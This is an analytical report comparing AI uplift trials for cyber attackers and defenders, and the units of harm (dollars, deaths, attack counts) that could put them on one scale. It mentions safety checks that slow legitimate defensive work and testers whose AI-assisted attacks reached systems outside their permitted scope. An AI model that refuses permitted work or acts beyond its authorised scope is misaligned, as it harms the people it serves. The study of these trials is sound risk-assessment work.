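# Converting defender time savings and attacker success rates into a common unit of net risk

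## Why saved minutes and completed attacks cannot be subtracted

An uplift trial measures how much an AI system changes what people can achieve. Researchers give some participants, chosen at random, access to the system and compare their results on a task with the results of those who work without it. The difference is the uplift. In cybersecurity, researchers have run such trials on people who stand in for attackers and on people who do defensive work. Attackers who want to steal data, extort money or damage a computer system have to complete an attack chain, a sequence of steps that runs from scouting a target, through exploiting a flaw in its software, to taking the data or wrecking the system. Defenders look for flaws, fix them and try to catch intruders. In larger organisations, much of this work falls to a security operations centre, the team that watches the organisation's systems,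 investigates alerts and responds to intrusions.

Trials on defenders mostly measure how fast people work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing. Professional analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. Trials on attackers mostly measure whether people succeed. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, volunteers attacked practice systems. Access to AI raised the share who completed the easiest attack chain by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants, though most of the study's estimates were too imprecise to rule out no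 effect.

The two trials tested different AI systems. Even if a single model had produced both results, someone deciding whether to release it could not tell from them whether total harm from cyberattacks would go up or down. The defenders' figure is a ratio between two speeds and the attackers' figure is a difference between two probabilities, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, and neither measures harm.

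### Harm enabled, harm averted and net risk

The two results can be compared once both are converted to expected harm, which is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Harm enabled is the expected harm added when attackers use AI and defenders don't change. Harm averted is the expected harm removed when defenders use AI and attackers don't change. Net risk is the change in expected harm when both sides have AI, compared with when neither does.

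Subtracting harm averted from harm enabled sometimes gives a close enough estimate of net risk, but it can also give the wrong sign. In an invented example, an industry without AI expects to lose $100 million a year to attacks. If only attackers had AI, the loss would rise to $150 million, so harm enabled is $50 million. If only defenders had it, the loss would fall to $60 million, so harm averted is $40 million. Subtraction gives a net increase of $10 million. But if the defenders' tools remove 40 per cent of losses whatever the attackers are using, the loss with AI on both sides is 60 per cent of $150 million, or $90 million, which is $10 million less than without AI. Subtraction could also understate net risk, for instance if attackers used AI to evade the defenders' tools.

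*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents how organisations use "uplift" in conflicting senses. One RAND paper counts any gain in human performance from AI. The UK institute has applied the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, which would exclude Bono's trial, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. Here uplift means the change, whether a gain or a loss, in what attackers or defenders achieve when they have an AI system, compared with those who lack it. The size of that change depends on what the comparison group can use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, give "merely having internet access" as a typical baseline, and a trial with that baseline measures only what AI adds beyond what people could do with a search engine.

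### Four gaps between the two results

A conversion has to deal with differences in outcome, in task, in population, and in how far each result lies from actual harm.

The most visible difference is in outcome. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found that administrators with an AI assistant finished their tasks in about 30 per cent less time. Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025), which announced a study run jointly with a vendor of AI analysts, put the time saved on alert investigations at 45 to 61 per cent. Both studies also found gains in accuracy. The value of the saved time depends on how analysts use it. A team that leaves half of its queue unread can catch more attacks, while one that already reads every reported email will catch the same attacks and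 finish earlier.

In one scenario, Bono assumed that the agent makes mistakes at roughly the rate Microsoft sees internally. Analysts with the agent still found about five times as many malicious emails per minute, but the share of malicious emails they caught did not differ significantly from the control group's. In a queue that both groups finished, the extra speed therefore brought no detectable gain in attacks stopped. Any gain in protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as queues that nobody had time to read before, or other work that the analysts could now take on.

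The tasks also differ in difficulty, which largely determines which outcome a researcher can use. Time is the natural measure when nearly everyone finishes a task, because completion rates hardly vary, but if nearly everyone fails, only the few who finish have times to compare. Sorting reported emails is routine work, and most of the messages are harmless. The attack chains were hard enough that almost nobody completed the more difficult ones, with or without AI. An uplift near zero on such a task is weak evidence about the next model, because a tool can help people get much further without helping any of them finish.

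Less than a month after RAND published the trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI agents available in April 2026 had solved every one of the same challenges. Each challenge took under an hour, all of them together cost less than $20, and the researchers' instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking. A harm estimate based on the original completion rates would therefore have described people using the chatbots of 2025.

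The participants in the two studies also represent different populations. Bono recruited professional security analysts, while RAND's participants stood in for would-be attackers below expert level. Scaling up the attackers' result requires knowing how many such people exist, how often they would try and against whom, while scaling up the defenders' result requires knowing which organisations would adopt the tool and how much they stand to lose. Even whether defenders outnumber attackers is open to argument. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists defenders' greater numbers among the advantages of defence, while OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes defenders as "often outnumbered and under-resourced". Both can be right, since defenders may outnumber attackers worldwide while a small hospital with two IT staff faces many criminal groups at once.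 Attackers also choose their targets, so the average defender may be the wrong one to study. If banks adopt a tool and hospitals do not, the hospitals' losses could rise even as average protection improves.

AI may also change the number of attackers. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most on the opening questions of an attack chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, in which the AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Outside a trial, the same effect might lead more people to attempt attacks. A trial's completion rate cannot measure that, because it covers only people who have already signed up.

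Finally, a completed attack chain is closer to harm than a saved minute. An attacker who completes a chain has already broken into something, while a defender who saves time still needs several other things to go right before anyone loses less money. Bono writes that improvements in analysts' throughput and recall (the share of malicious emails they catch) "translate directly into reduced loss". This is plausible, but Bono assumes it and did not measure losses.

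A defender who finds a software flaw can still be several steps from preventing harm. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a pilot in which nine public organisations used AI models to search their published code. For £13,000 in model fees, they turned up 407 findings and fixed all the critical ones. They saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The harm averted therefore depends on how many of these flaws an attacker would have found and used before somebody fixed them anyway, which the pilot could not observe. The organisers concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing". Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations with early access to one of the company's models had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The National Academies' *Implications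 of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that this work is slow because deploying a fix takes coordination across teams and care not to break the systems that people rely on, whereas AI can compress much of an attacker's work into fewer steps.

The attacker's success rate does not measure harm either. Sperisen and colleagues point out that the practice systems were passive, with nobody watching them or trying to throw the intruder out. They call for tests with active defenders and note that offence-only tests leave out the defenders' "counterbalancing uplift". Still, converting a completed attack into a loss takes fewer assumptions than converting a saved minute into a prevented loss. This creates a bias, because an evaluator who converts only the attacks will conclude that every capable model adds risk.

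### Who needs the answer

Developers face the question whenever they release a capable model, because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the company's first "Critical" rating of a model for cybersecurity, meaning that the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first reserved its most advanced security functions for a small group of testers. Two days later, it released the model broadly, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to get around its restrictions, against 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI also warned that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate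 work, including defensive security. It gave a figure for refusals, which bear on the harm enabled, but described the lost defensive work, which bears on the harm averted, only in words. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the restrictions were too tight or too loose.

Anthropic tried to separate the two effects by choosing who got access. Its *Project Glasswing* gave selected defenders a "head start" with a model it had not released publicly. In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations and made general release conditional on safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. The calculation should include that forecast, because holding a model back prevents harm only until attackers can get something similar elsewhere.

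Governments face the same decision with less information. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company responded by disabling them for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specifics, but the company understood the concern to be a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models had the capability in question and that defenders used it every day. In effect, it argued that the model enabled almost no harm, because attackers had alternatives, and averted a substantial amount. In Anthropic's account of the dispute, nobody estimated either quantity. Bengio and colleagues describe limiting AI's use in attacks without stifling defensive innovation as a central challenge for policymakers.

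Evaluators run the tests that the other two groups rely on, but have no agreed method to offer them. The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities, and judged shifts in the balance between attackers and defenders "difficult to measure". It expects that attackers will benefit in the near term and that defenders may benefit in the longer run. For now, people mostly rely on opinion to judge the net effect. Cybersecurity Dive reported on a survey in which more than eight in ten experts thought AI "very likely" to improve every defensive capability they were asked about, while 57 per cent said it was helping attackers more for the time being. These answers are compatible, because AI can make every defensive task easier while helping attackers more, but a survey of this kind cannot measure how much more.

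Estimating net risk from the trials starts with establishing exactly what each one measured and choosing a unit of harm, such as expected annual loss, which is the number of attempts per year times the chance that each succeeds times the average loss per success. Completion rates and saved time are then converted into that unit separately, with corrections for task difficulty, population and adoption. The next steps are to combine the two sides, account for how attackers and defenders respond to each other, and check the result against real attacks, before trying the method on biological threats and judging how far to trust it.

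## Read the trials: what was measured, on whom and on which tasks

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that the term "uplift study" doesn't specify a study's design, the quantity it was meant to estimate or the direction of the effect. Converting a result into expected harm requires all three, as well as the results of people who had no AI. An 18-point gain in completion multiplies attackers' successes by ten if their completion rate without AI is 2 per cent, but by only 1.3 if it is 60 per cent. The age of the AI system also matters, since the earliest defence trial described here began in October 2023 and the latest attack trials came out in 2026.

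### Timed exercises for defenders

Microsoft's staff ran four of the main defence studies, all on Microsoft products. Three concern Security Copilot, an assistant built into the company's security and administration software. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 147 security professionals and 149 novices with basic IT skills, with a random half of each group given the assistant. Everyone investigated a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated fraud run from a hijacked mailbox. They answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary of what had happened.

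Professionals with the assistant scored 9.74 out of 15 on the questions, against 9.07 for those without it, a 7 per cent improvement that was just statistically significant. Novices gained far more, rising from 7.15 to 9.67, about level with the assisted professionals. Edelman and colleagues warn that their tasks matched the assistant's features more closely than real work would. The researchers also took away the professionals' usual tools, so the unassisted professionals had fewer tools than they were used to.

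Time is harder to compare because the two groups did work of different quality. Many novices without the assistant seem to have given up and guessed, which is quick. Edelman and colleagues therefore used the control group to estimate how task time rises with accuracy, then predicted how long that group would have needed to match the assisted group's accuracy. Compared with that prediction, assisted professionals took 23 per cent less time and assisted novices 26 per cent less. These savings are partly hypothetical because they depend on the estimated link between time and accuracy. In measured time, novices with the assistant finished only 5 minutes sooner than those without it, although they believed it had saved them 38 minutes. Surveys that ask analysts how much time AI saves them are therefore a poor basis for any conversion.

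With the assistant, professionals did worse on the task closest to stopping an attack than their average suggests. On the questions about how to respond, those with the assistant took 26 per cent longer and were no more accurate. Edelman and colleagues suspect loading time, since the assistant often took 20 seconds or more to open and this was by far the shortest task. That is plausible, and later versions may well load faster. But Microsoft's infographic about the trial, *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, gives the 22 per cent overall gain in speed and the gains on three tasks, and omits the response task.

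Bono and Xu used the same method for holding accuracy constant in their trial on IT administration. Their 181 participants were freelancers, about half of whom had at most a year's experience managing devices. Participants with Copilot averaged 6.97 out of 11 on accuracy, 35 per cent higher than the 5.18 averaged by those without it. The effect grew with task complexity. The gain on multiple-choice questions was 12 per cent and not significant. On open questions, participants with Copilot found about two and a half times as many of the relevant facts and took 61 per cent less time.

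Bono and Xu let the control group use any other tools, and a quarter of its members said they had used another AI system, mostly ChatGPT. The trial therefore measured what Microsoft's product adds to tools that people already had. Its result is probably too low for estimating net risk, which requires comparing a world with AI to one without it.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran its study with Dropzone AI, which supported the project and makes the product tested. The alliance's own analysts handled the data and, by its account, kept editorial control. The study randomly assigned 148 people with experience of security operations or incident response to investigate two alerts with or without the product. One alert concerned unauthorised access to cloud storage and the other a run of failed logins.

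The two published versions of this study's accuracy results differ. The alliance's press release puts the gains at 22 and 29 per cent. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the report's own scores, which are 97 per cent with AI and 86 without in the first scenario, and 85 and 81 in the second. Those are gains of 11 and 4 percentage points, or relative gains of 13 and 5 per cent, and neither pair matches the press release. The scores are better for a conversion because they show how much went wrong without AI. If they represent the share of correct conclusions, mistakes fell from 14 in 100 to 3 in the first scenario, but only from 19 to 15 in the second.

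The headline figures do not include the same study's result on fatigue. Between the first investigation and the second, the completeness of the work fell by 29 per cent among analysts working by hand and by 16 per cent among those with AI. If that pattern holds over a full shift, a short exercise understates the benefit of AI.

### What the phishing trial measured

Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent produced the largest figures on the defence side, and also the easiest to misread. Each of 167 professional analysts worked through a queue of 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group of 52 got the emails in random order. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email with a brief reason, and the emails it had flagged came first. The remaining 59 got the emails in that same order but did not know that an AI had sorted them, so Bono could separate the value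 of the sorting from that of the explanations.

The figure of 6.5 is calculated for a way of working that nobody in the trial used. In the product, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless and analysts read only the rest. Analysts in the trial read every email, and Bono used their results on the flagged ones to calculate how productive they would have been reading only those. Only 11 of the 93 emails in the underlying sample were malicious, and the agent classified all 93 correctly, so an analyst using the product would read about one email in eight. Skipping the others accounts for 83 per cent of the productivity gain. When analysts with the agent's verdicts read the whole queue, they were not significantly faster per email than the control group.

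The ratio therefore depends heavily on how much harmless mail is in the queue, so two organisations with the same agent and equally good analysts could get quite different ratios. If a fifth of the emails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80 per cent, the ratio falls from 6.5 to 3.1. If 30 per cent are malicious, it is between 2.0 and 2.6.

The 77 per cent improvement in accuracy has a similar problem. It refers to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged emails that are malicious. F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.93, mostly because precision rose from 0.42 to 1.00. Precision was almost certain to rise because every email the agent passed on was malicious, so the analysts could not raise a false alarm. False alarms waste time, but missed malicious emails can let attackers in. Recall improved much less, from 0.79 to 0.88, even with an agent that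 made no mistakes.

Bono also planted some wrong verdicts to see whether analysts would catch them. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the control group on the same kind of email. Under the product's arrangement, no analyst would look at such an email. An estimate of harm averted should include this figure as well as the favourable ones, particularly if attackers learn how to fool the agent.

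### Live operations and harder defensive tasks

Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, used records of real incidents, whereas the results above all come from exercises. They matched 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar organisations that had not, using characteristics such as industry, country and number of software licences. The data cover 95,522 incidents over six months in 2024. For each incident, they measured the time to resolution, from when an analyst opens it to when the team marks it as resolved. They then compared the change in this time among adopters with the change among non-adopters.

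From the third month after adoption, time to resolution was 30 per cent lower among adopters than the comparison predicted. It was 3 per cent higher in the first month and 13 per cent lower in the second, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Bono and colleagues suggest that organisations need time to fit the tool into their work. The 30 per cent reduction is only just significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.0487). The model uses the logarithm of time. If the published standard error is on that scale, which roughly reproduces the p-value, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of under 1 per cent to one of about 51 per cent.

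The study was also observational. An organisation might buy Copilot in the same month that it gets a bigger budget and hires more analysts, and the organisations that expect to gain most are the most likely to buy it. Bono and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present the 30 per cent as a proven effect of the tool.

The study's time measure provides limited evidence about harm because it starts when an analyst opens the incident, leaving out how long the alert sat unread. Bono and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 67 per cent of incidents go unresolved, which suggests that for many teams the wait before an analyst opens an incident matters more than the handling time. They also excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve, which may include many of the serious intrusions. Incidents at the adopting organisations took 58 minutes on average before adoption, so the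 saving is about 17 minutes per incident.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied people who were not professional analysts. They asked 34 people to judge emails and 24 people with a computer science background to judge whether samples of network traffic showed an intrusion. Each participant did some of the work alone and some with a chatbot. On the emails, recall rose from 0.91 without the chatbot to 0.94 with it. On the network traffic, which participants found much harder, it rose from 0.59 to 0.75.

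The second gain looks substantial, but each person judged only two traffic samples alone and two with the chatbot. Everyone worked alone first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. How people used the advice is more informative. Across both tasks, participants corrected a wrong answer after good advice 28 times and abandoned a right answer after bad advice 8 times. In the email task, they followed the chatbot's advice more readily when it sounded certain.

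Other studies follow working analysts over longer periods but lack the comparison needed to measure uplift. CSIRO (2025) analysed ten months of data from the security company eSentire, where 45 analysts asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions. The analysts wanted a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4 per cent of these questions. They mostly wanted help interpreting data, reading code and editing text. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes researchers who worked inside a university's security operations centre and built an AI companion for its analysts, most of them students, to use on live tickets. Studies like these show where analysts use AI in their work, which helps in judging whether a trial's tasks are realistic.

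Fixing a flaw is closer to preventing harm than any of these tasks, but it has the least evidence. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) gave eight PhD students 20 minutes at a time to find and repair flaws in real open-source code, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. They ran hidden security tests on each repair to catch any that looked right but left the flaw exploitable. Repairs took an average of 13.8 minutes with the chatbot and 15.6 without, and the share that passed all the security tests was 50 per cent with it and 44 per cent without. Each condition had 16 submissions, so the difference in pass rates comes from one repair. The chatbot was gpt-4o-mini, a small model that was already old. Biolo and colleagues treat this as a pilot for a study of 60 developers, which would measure speed and success on a defensive task where failure leaves a system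 open to attack.

### Trials on attackers

Meta ran an early attack trial, with its own staff as participants, before releasing its Llama 3 models. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) had 31 experts in offensive security and 31 novices spend an hour on hacking challenges with only ordinary tools such as search engines, and another hour with Llama 3 405B, the largest of the models. The model did not significantly raise completion rates. Results varied so much between participants that the trial could have detected only a large effect, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. The trial is therefore weak evidence even about the models of 2024, and provides almost no evidence about those of 2026.

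Aguirre and colleagues ran the larger RAND trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. The three attack chains covered network operations, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants had eight hours, according to the follow-up by Sperisen and colleagues.

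RAND's summary of the trial reports that completion of the easiest chain rose by 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but it omits the underlying completion rates and the margins of error. As a rough guide to those margins, suppose that half of the participants were novices, that all the novices tried the easiest chain, and that AI raised their completion rate from 20 to 38 per cent. With about 39 novices in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about minus 2 to plus 38 points. A trial of this size can miss an effect that would matter a great deal across thousands of would-be attackers.

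The trial tested models with their safeguards in place, which also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request at least once, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. Criminals who used a model without safeguards, or who had practice at getting round them, might have gained more.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a trial from Shenzhen, found a much larger effect with a newer tool. It studied penetration testing, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers recruited 40 people, paired them by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent, Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a company-style network.

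All 40 participants broke into the outer zone, which faced the internet, so a test of that zone alone would have shown no uplift. In the internal network behind it, 13 of the 20 people with AI got a result (65 per cent), against 3 of the 20 without (15 per cent). Treating the two groups as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 24 to 76 percentage points for the difference, which is wide but well above zero.

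Yu and colleagues also counted security findings and scored them by severity. People with AI averaged 15.3 findings and 66 points, compared with 5.6 findings and 27 points for people without it. These measures track harm less well than access to the internal network does. The same agent running alone scored 76 points, more than the average person using it, but never got past the outer zone. The best individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI, so the tool raised the average score but not the highest one.

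The gains came with a drawback that most trials do not measure. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI attacked or scanned systems outside the area they had permission to test, compared with 2 of the 20 without. This limit does not apply to criminals, who have no permission to begin with. But for a company that hires testers, such actions could disrupt working systems, and that damage should be subtracted from any estimate of harm averted.

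The largest numbers come from a contest in which Hack The Box, a hacking-training platform, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Of the AI teams, 73 per cent solved at least one challenge, against 46 per cent of the human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the results as possibly the largest controlled dataset of its kind, but the teams chose whether to use AI. Those that built and entered an agent may have been more skilled or more motivated.

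Vendors' interests could also bias a comparison of attack and defence. A company testing its own security product has an interest in finding a large benefit for defenders, and a developer testing its own model for misuse has an interest in finding a small benefit for attackers. Either bias would make AI look better for security than it is. Nothing suggests that Microsoft or Meta misreported results, and Microsoft published the unflattering result on the response task. But while the main attack trials now come from outside the companies that make the models, there is no independent defence trial of similar size.

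### The results side by side

The table judges a task's difficulty by how well people did without AI, because researchers' labels of "easy" or "hard" mean little across such different tasks. Time savings marked "adjusted" are estimated with accuracy held constant.

| Trial | People and design | Task | Difficulty: result without AI | Outcome unit | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence** | | | | | |
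| Edelman and colleagues | 147 professionals, randomised | Investigate simulated intrusions | Moderate: 9.07 of 15 | Points; minutes | 9.74 of 15; 23% less time (adjusted) |
| Edelman and colleagues | 149 novices, randomised | Same | Harder for them: 7.15 of 15 | Points; minutes | 9.67 of 15; 26% less time (adjusted) |
| Bono and Xu | 181 freelancers, randomised | Troubleshoot sign-ins and devices | Moderate: 5.18 of 11 | Points; minutes | 6.97 of 11; 30% less time (adjusted) |
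| Bono and colleagues | 177 organisations, matched, not randomised | Resolve real incidents | Routine: 58 minutes on average | Time to resolution | 30% less from the third month |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 analysts, randomised | Investigate two alerts | Fairly easy: 86% and 81% accurate | Accuracy; minutes | 97% and 85%; 45% and 61% less time |
| Bono | 167 analysts, randomised to three groups | Sort reported emails | Moderate: 79% of malicious emails caught | Malicious emails caught per minute; share caught | Up to 6.5 times as many; 88% at best |
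| Tariq and colleagues | 34 non-experts, each with and without AI | Judge emails | Easy: 91% of phishing caught | Share caught | 94% |
| Tariq and colleagues | 24 non-experts, each with and without AI | Spot intrusions in traffic data | Hard: 59% caught | Share caught | 75% |
| Biolo and colleagues | 8 PhD students, each with and without AI | Repair a software flaw | Hard: 44% passed security tests | Share passing; minutes | 50%; 13.8 minutes instead of 15.6 |
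| **Attack** | | | | | |
| Wan and colleagues | 62 employees, each with and without AI | Hacking challenges, one hour | Mixed: success varied widely | Completion rate | No significant change |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 volunteers, randomised | Easiest attack chain | Easiest of the three | Completion rate | Novices +18 points; technical participants +5 |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Same | Two harder attack chains | Very hard: almost nobody finished | Completion rate | Almost nobody finished |
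| Yu and colleagues | 40 people, randomised within matched pairs | Reach a company's internal network | Hard: 15% got there | Share with a result there | 65% |
| Hack The Box | 1,078 teams, self-selected | Contest of 36 challenges | Mixed: 46% solved at least one | Share solving at least one | 73% |

The contrast between saved minutes and completed attacks is only partial, because most of the defence trials also measured accuracy and RAND also measured speed. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, although neither difference was statistically significant. Those speeds correspond to time savings of 55 per cent for novices and 29 per cent for technical participants, and the latter is close to the 23 to 30 per cent that Microsoft found for defenders.

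That resemblance is weak evidence, because RAND could time only the people who finished, and AI may have changed who they were. If AI helped slower participants finish, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the true gain for any one person would be larger than 2.2. If it mainly helped quicker ones finish, the true gain would be smaller. Bono and colleagues have a milder version of the same problem, because they timed only incidents resolved within 12 hours.

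Success rates are not much easier to compare, even in the same unit. With the phishing agent, the share of malicious emails caught rose by about 9 percentage points at best, and AI raised novices' completion rate on RAND's easiest chain by 18 points. The first is a change in the chance of spotting a single email, while the second is a change in the chance of carrying out a whole attack. A company may also receive thousands of malicious emails for every intruder who reaches its internal network.

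### Which figures to carry forward

The rise from 15 to 65 per cent in the Shenzhen trial is the most useful single result on attackers, because it has a baseline, it concerns a stage that a real intruder has to pass, and participants used a fairly recent agent. The trial covered only 20 pairs of people and one network, so any calculation should try values across the whole interval. Authorised testers do the same work for defenders, so the result could measure either what intruders with similar skills could do or a gain for defence, though it counts as the latter only if someone fixes what the testers find.

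RAND's 18 and 5 points are useful as estimates for less skilled attackers using the chatbots of 2025, with a range that includes zero. Converting them into extra successful attacks requires completion rates for people without AI. The near-zero result on the harder chains is already out of date because AI agents can now solve those challenges. RAND's speed ratios are too uncertain to use except to test how much a result depends on them.

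On the defence side, the 30 per cent fall in time to resolution is the best starting point, because it comes from real incidents and response time is at least plausibly linked to the size of a loss. The estimate should use a range from roughly zero to 50 per cent. The 23 per cent saving among professionals, from a randomised trial, is a reasonable check on it, provided the slower result on the response task is reported alongside. The useful quantities from the phishing trial are the share of malicious emails that analysts catch and the extra misses when the agent is wrong. An organisation can use the factor of 6.5 only if it knows how much of its own queue is harmless and how many reports it currently leaves unread.

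Several prominent figures should not be used in the conversion. F1 scores and relative gains in "accuracy" combine missed attacks with false alarms or other errors, although their consequences are very different. Severity scores and counts of findings depend on how the researchers chose to award points. The contest results compare different kinds of teams. Participants' own estimates of the time they saved were wrong by a factor of seven in the one trial that checked them.

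The remaining figures come from different years. The live-operations data are from 2024 and the professionals' 23 per cent is from the turn of that year, while the Shenzhen participants used an agent from 2026. Comparing the older defence results with the newer attack result would include two years of AI progress for attackers but not for defenders.

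## Choose the unit of harm

Analysts of cyber risk usually measure harm in money. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) chose units according to the type of risk and used US dollars for cyberattacks. Expected annual loss in dollars lets an evaluator add up losses from ransom payments and emptied bank accounts, then compare the total with legal limits or the cost of a safeguard. But it leaves out harms without a price and doesn't distinguish many small losses from one enormous one. It also counts $1,000 stolen from a pensioner the same as $1,000 stolen from a bank.

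### What the other units keep and lose

The number of successful attacks is closer to what the attack trials measured, and it needs no data on losses. But the count depends on what counts as success. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) cites a UK government survey in which 43 per cent of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. Only 16 per cent of those businesses reported a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files. Counting every incident gives about six times as many victims as counting only the harmful ones.

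A count also gives every success the same weight. In a survey of about 10,000 American adults that Lukosiute and colleagues also use, three times as many people paid for goods that never arrived as lost money to bank or card fraud, but the bank and card fraud cost about ten times as much in total.

Counting exploited vulnerabilities suits decisions about patching, because attackers and defenders are competing over the same flaws. However, a flaw that exposes a single server counts the same as one in widely used software that can expose thousands of organisations, and many scams need no software flaw. The count also depends on knowing which flaws attackers would have used, which was unknown in the UK pilot.

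Hours of skilled labour are a natural candidate for a common unit because researchers can time people on both sides, but an hour saved by an attacker does not cancel an hour saved by a defender. Hours also work badly for novices who could not have completed an attack in any amount of time. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues that measured how far AI reduces the resources needed for an attack's bottlenecks, the steps that take at least a tenth of its total resources. Such measurements can show that AI is helping attackers before any of them succeeds. Multiplying defenders' saved time by a wage gives the dollars saved on defence, not the harm averted.

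Counting deaths includes a harm that most estimates of cybercrime omit. Deaths are an obvious unit for biological threats, but cyberattacks usually cause them indirectly, for instance by delaying hospital treatment, so it is hard to say how many deaths an attack caused. A count of deaths also leaves out nearly all fraud and theft.

### Converting deaths into money

Governments combine deaths with financial losses by using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year, currently sets the value of a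 statistical life at that amount.

At that value, 50 deaths are equivalent to $710 million. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The two thresholds are therefore roughly similar, at least when most of the victims die.

Economists and regulators disagree about the value of a statistical life, partly because richer people can pay more for safety, so the value rises with income. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* gives averages of about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million in OECD and high-income countries. With those figures, an attack that killed ten hospital patients in a poor country would count as about an eighth as harmful as the same attack in a rich one. The evidence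 for poorer countries is also thin. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) found only 26 studies across 172 countries.

Age is another source of dispute. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that had valued children's lives at twice the adult figure. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission objected that the doubling rested on a small number of surveys and that the value halved suddenly at age 18. A month earlier, the Environmental Protection Agency had stopped putting a money value on lives saved by its rules on two air pollutants, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency called its past valuations too uncertain, which may be fair, but leaving deaths out of a total gives them a value of zero.

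Values of a statistical life come from small risks spread over many people, so they may not hold for an event that kills thousands at once. It is safer to report deaths separately and, where a decision needs a single total, to show a range. Ten deaths would add $10 million at the OECD's lower average and $142 million at the US value.

### How large is the baseline?

To convert a percentage change in crime into dollars, an evaluator needs to know how much harm crime already causes. Lukosiute and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI reviewed 27 published estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. One of the highest, $22.5 trillion, came from a RAND model that applied the losses from about 900 unusually costly incidents to whole industries. The GovAI team's own estimate, which has three parts, is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent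 interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

| Part | Calculation | Rounded total |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' direct losses | $49 per US adult × 1.25 for inflation ÷ 0.30 for crimes outside the survey × 267 million adults × 3.8 to scale to the world economy | $200 billion |
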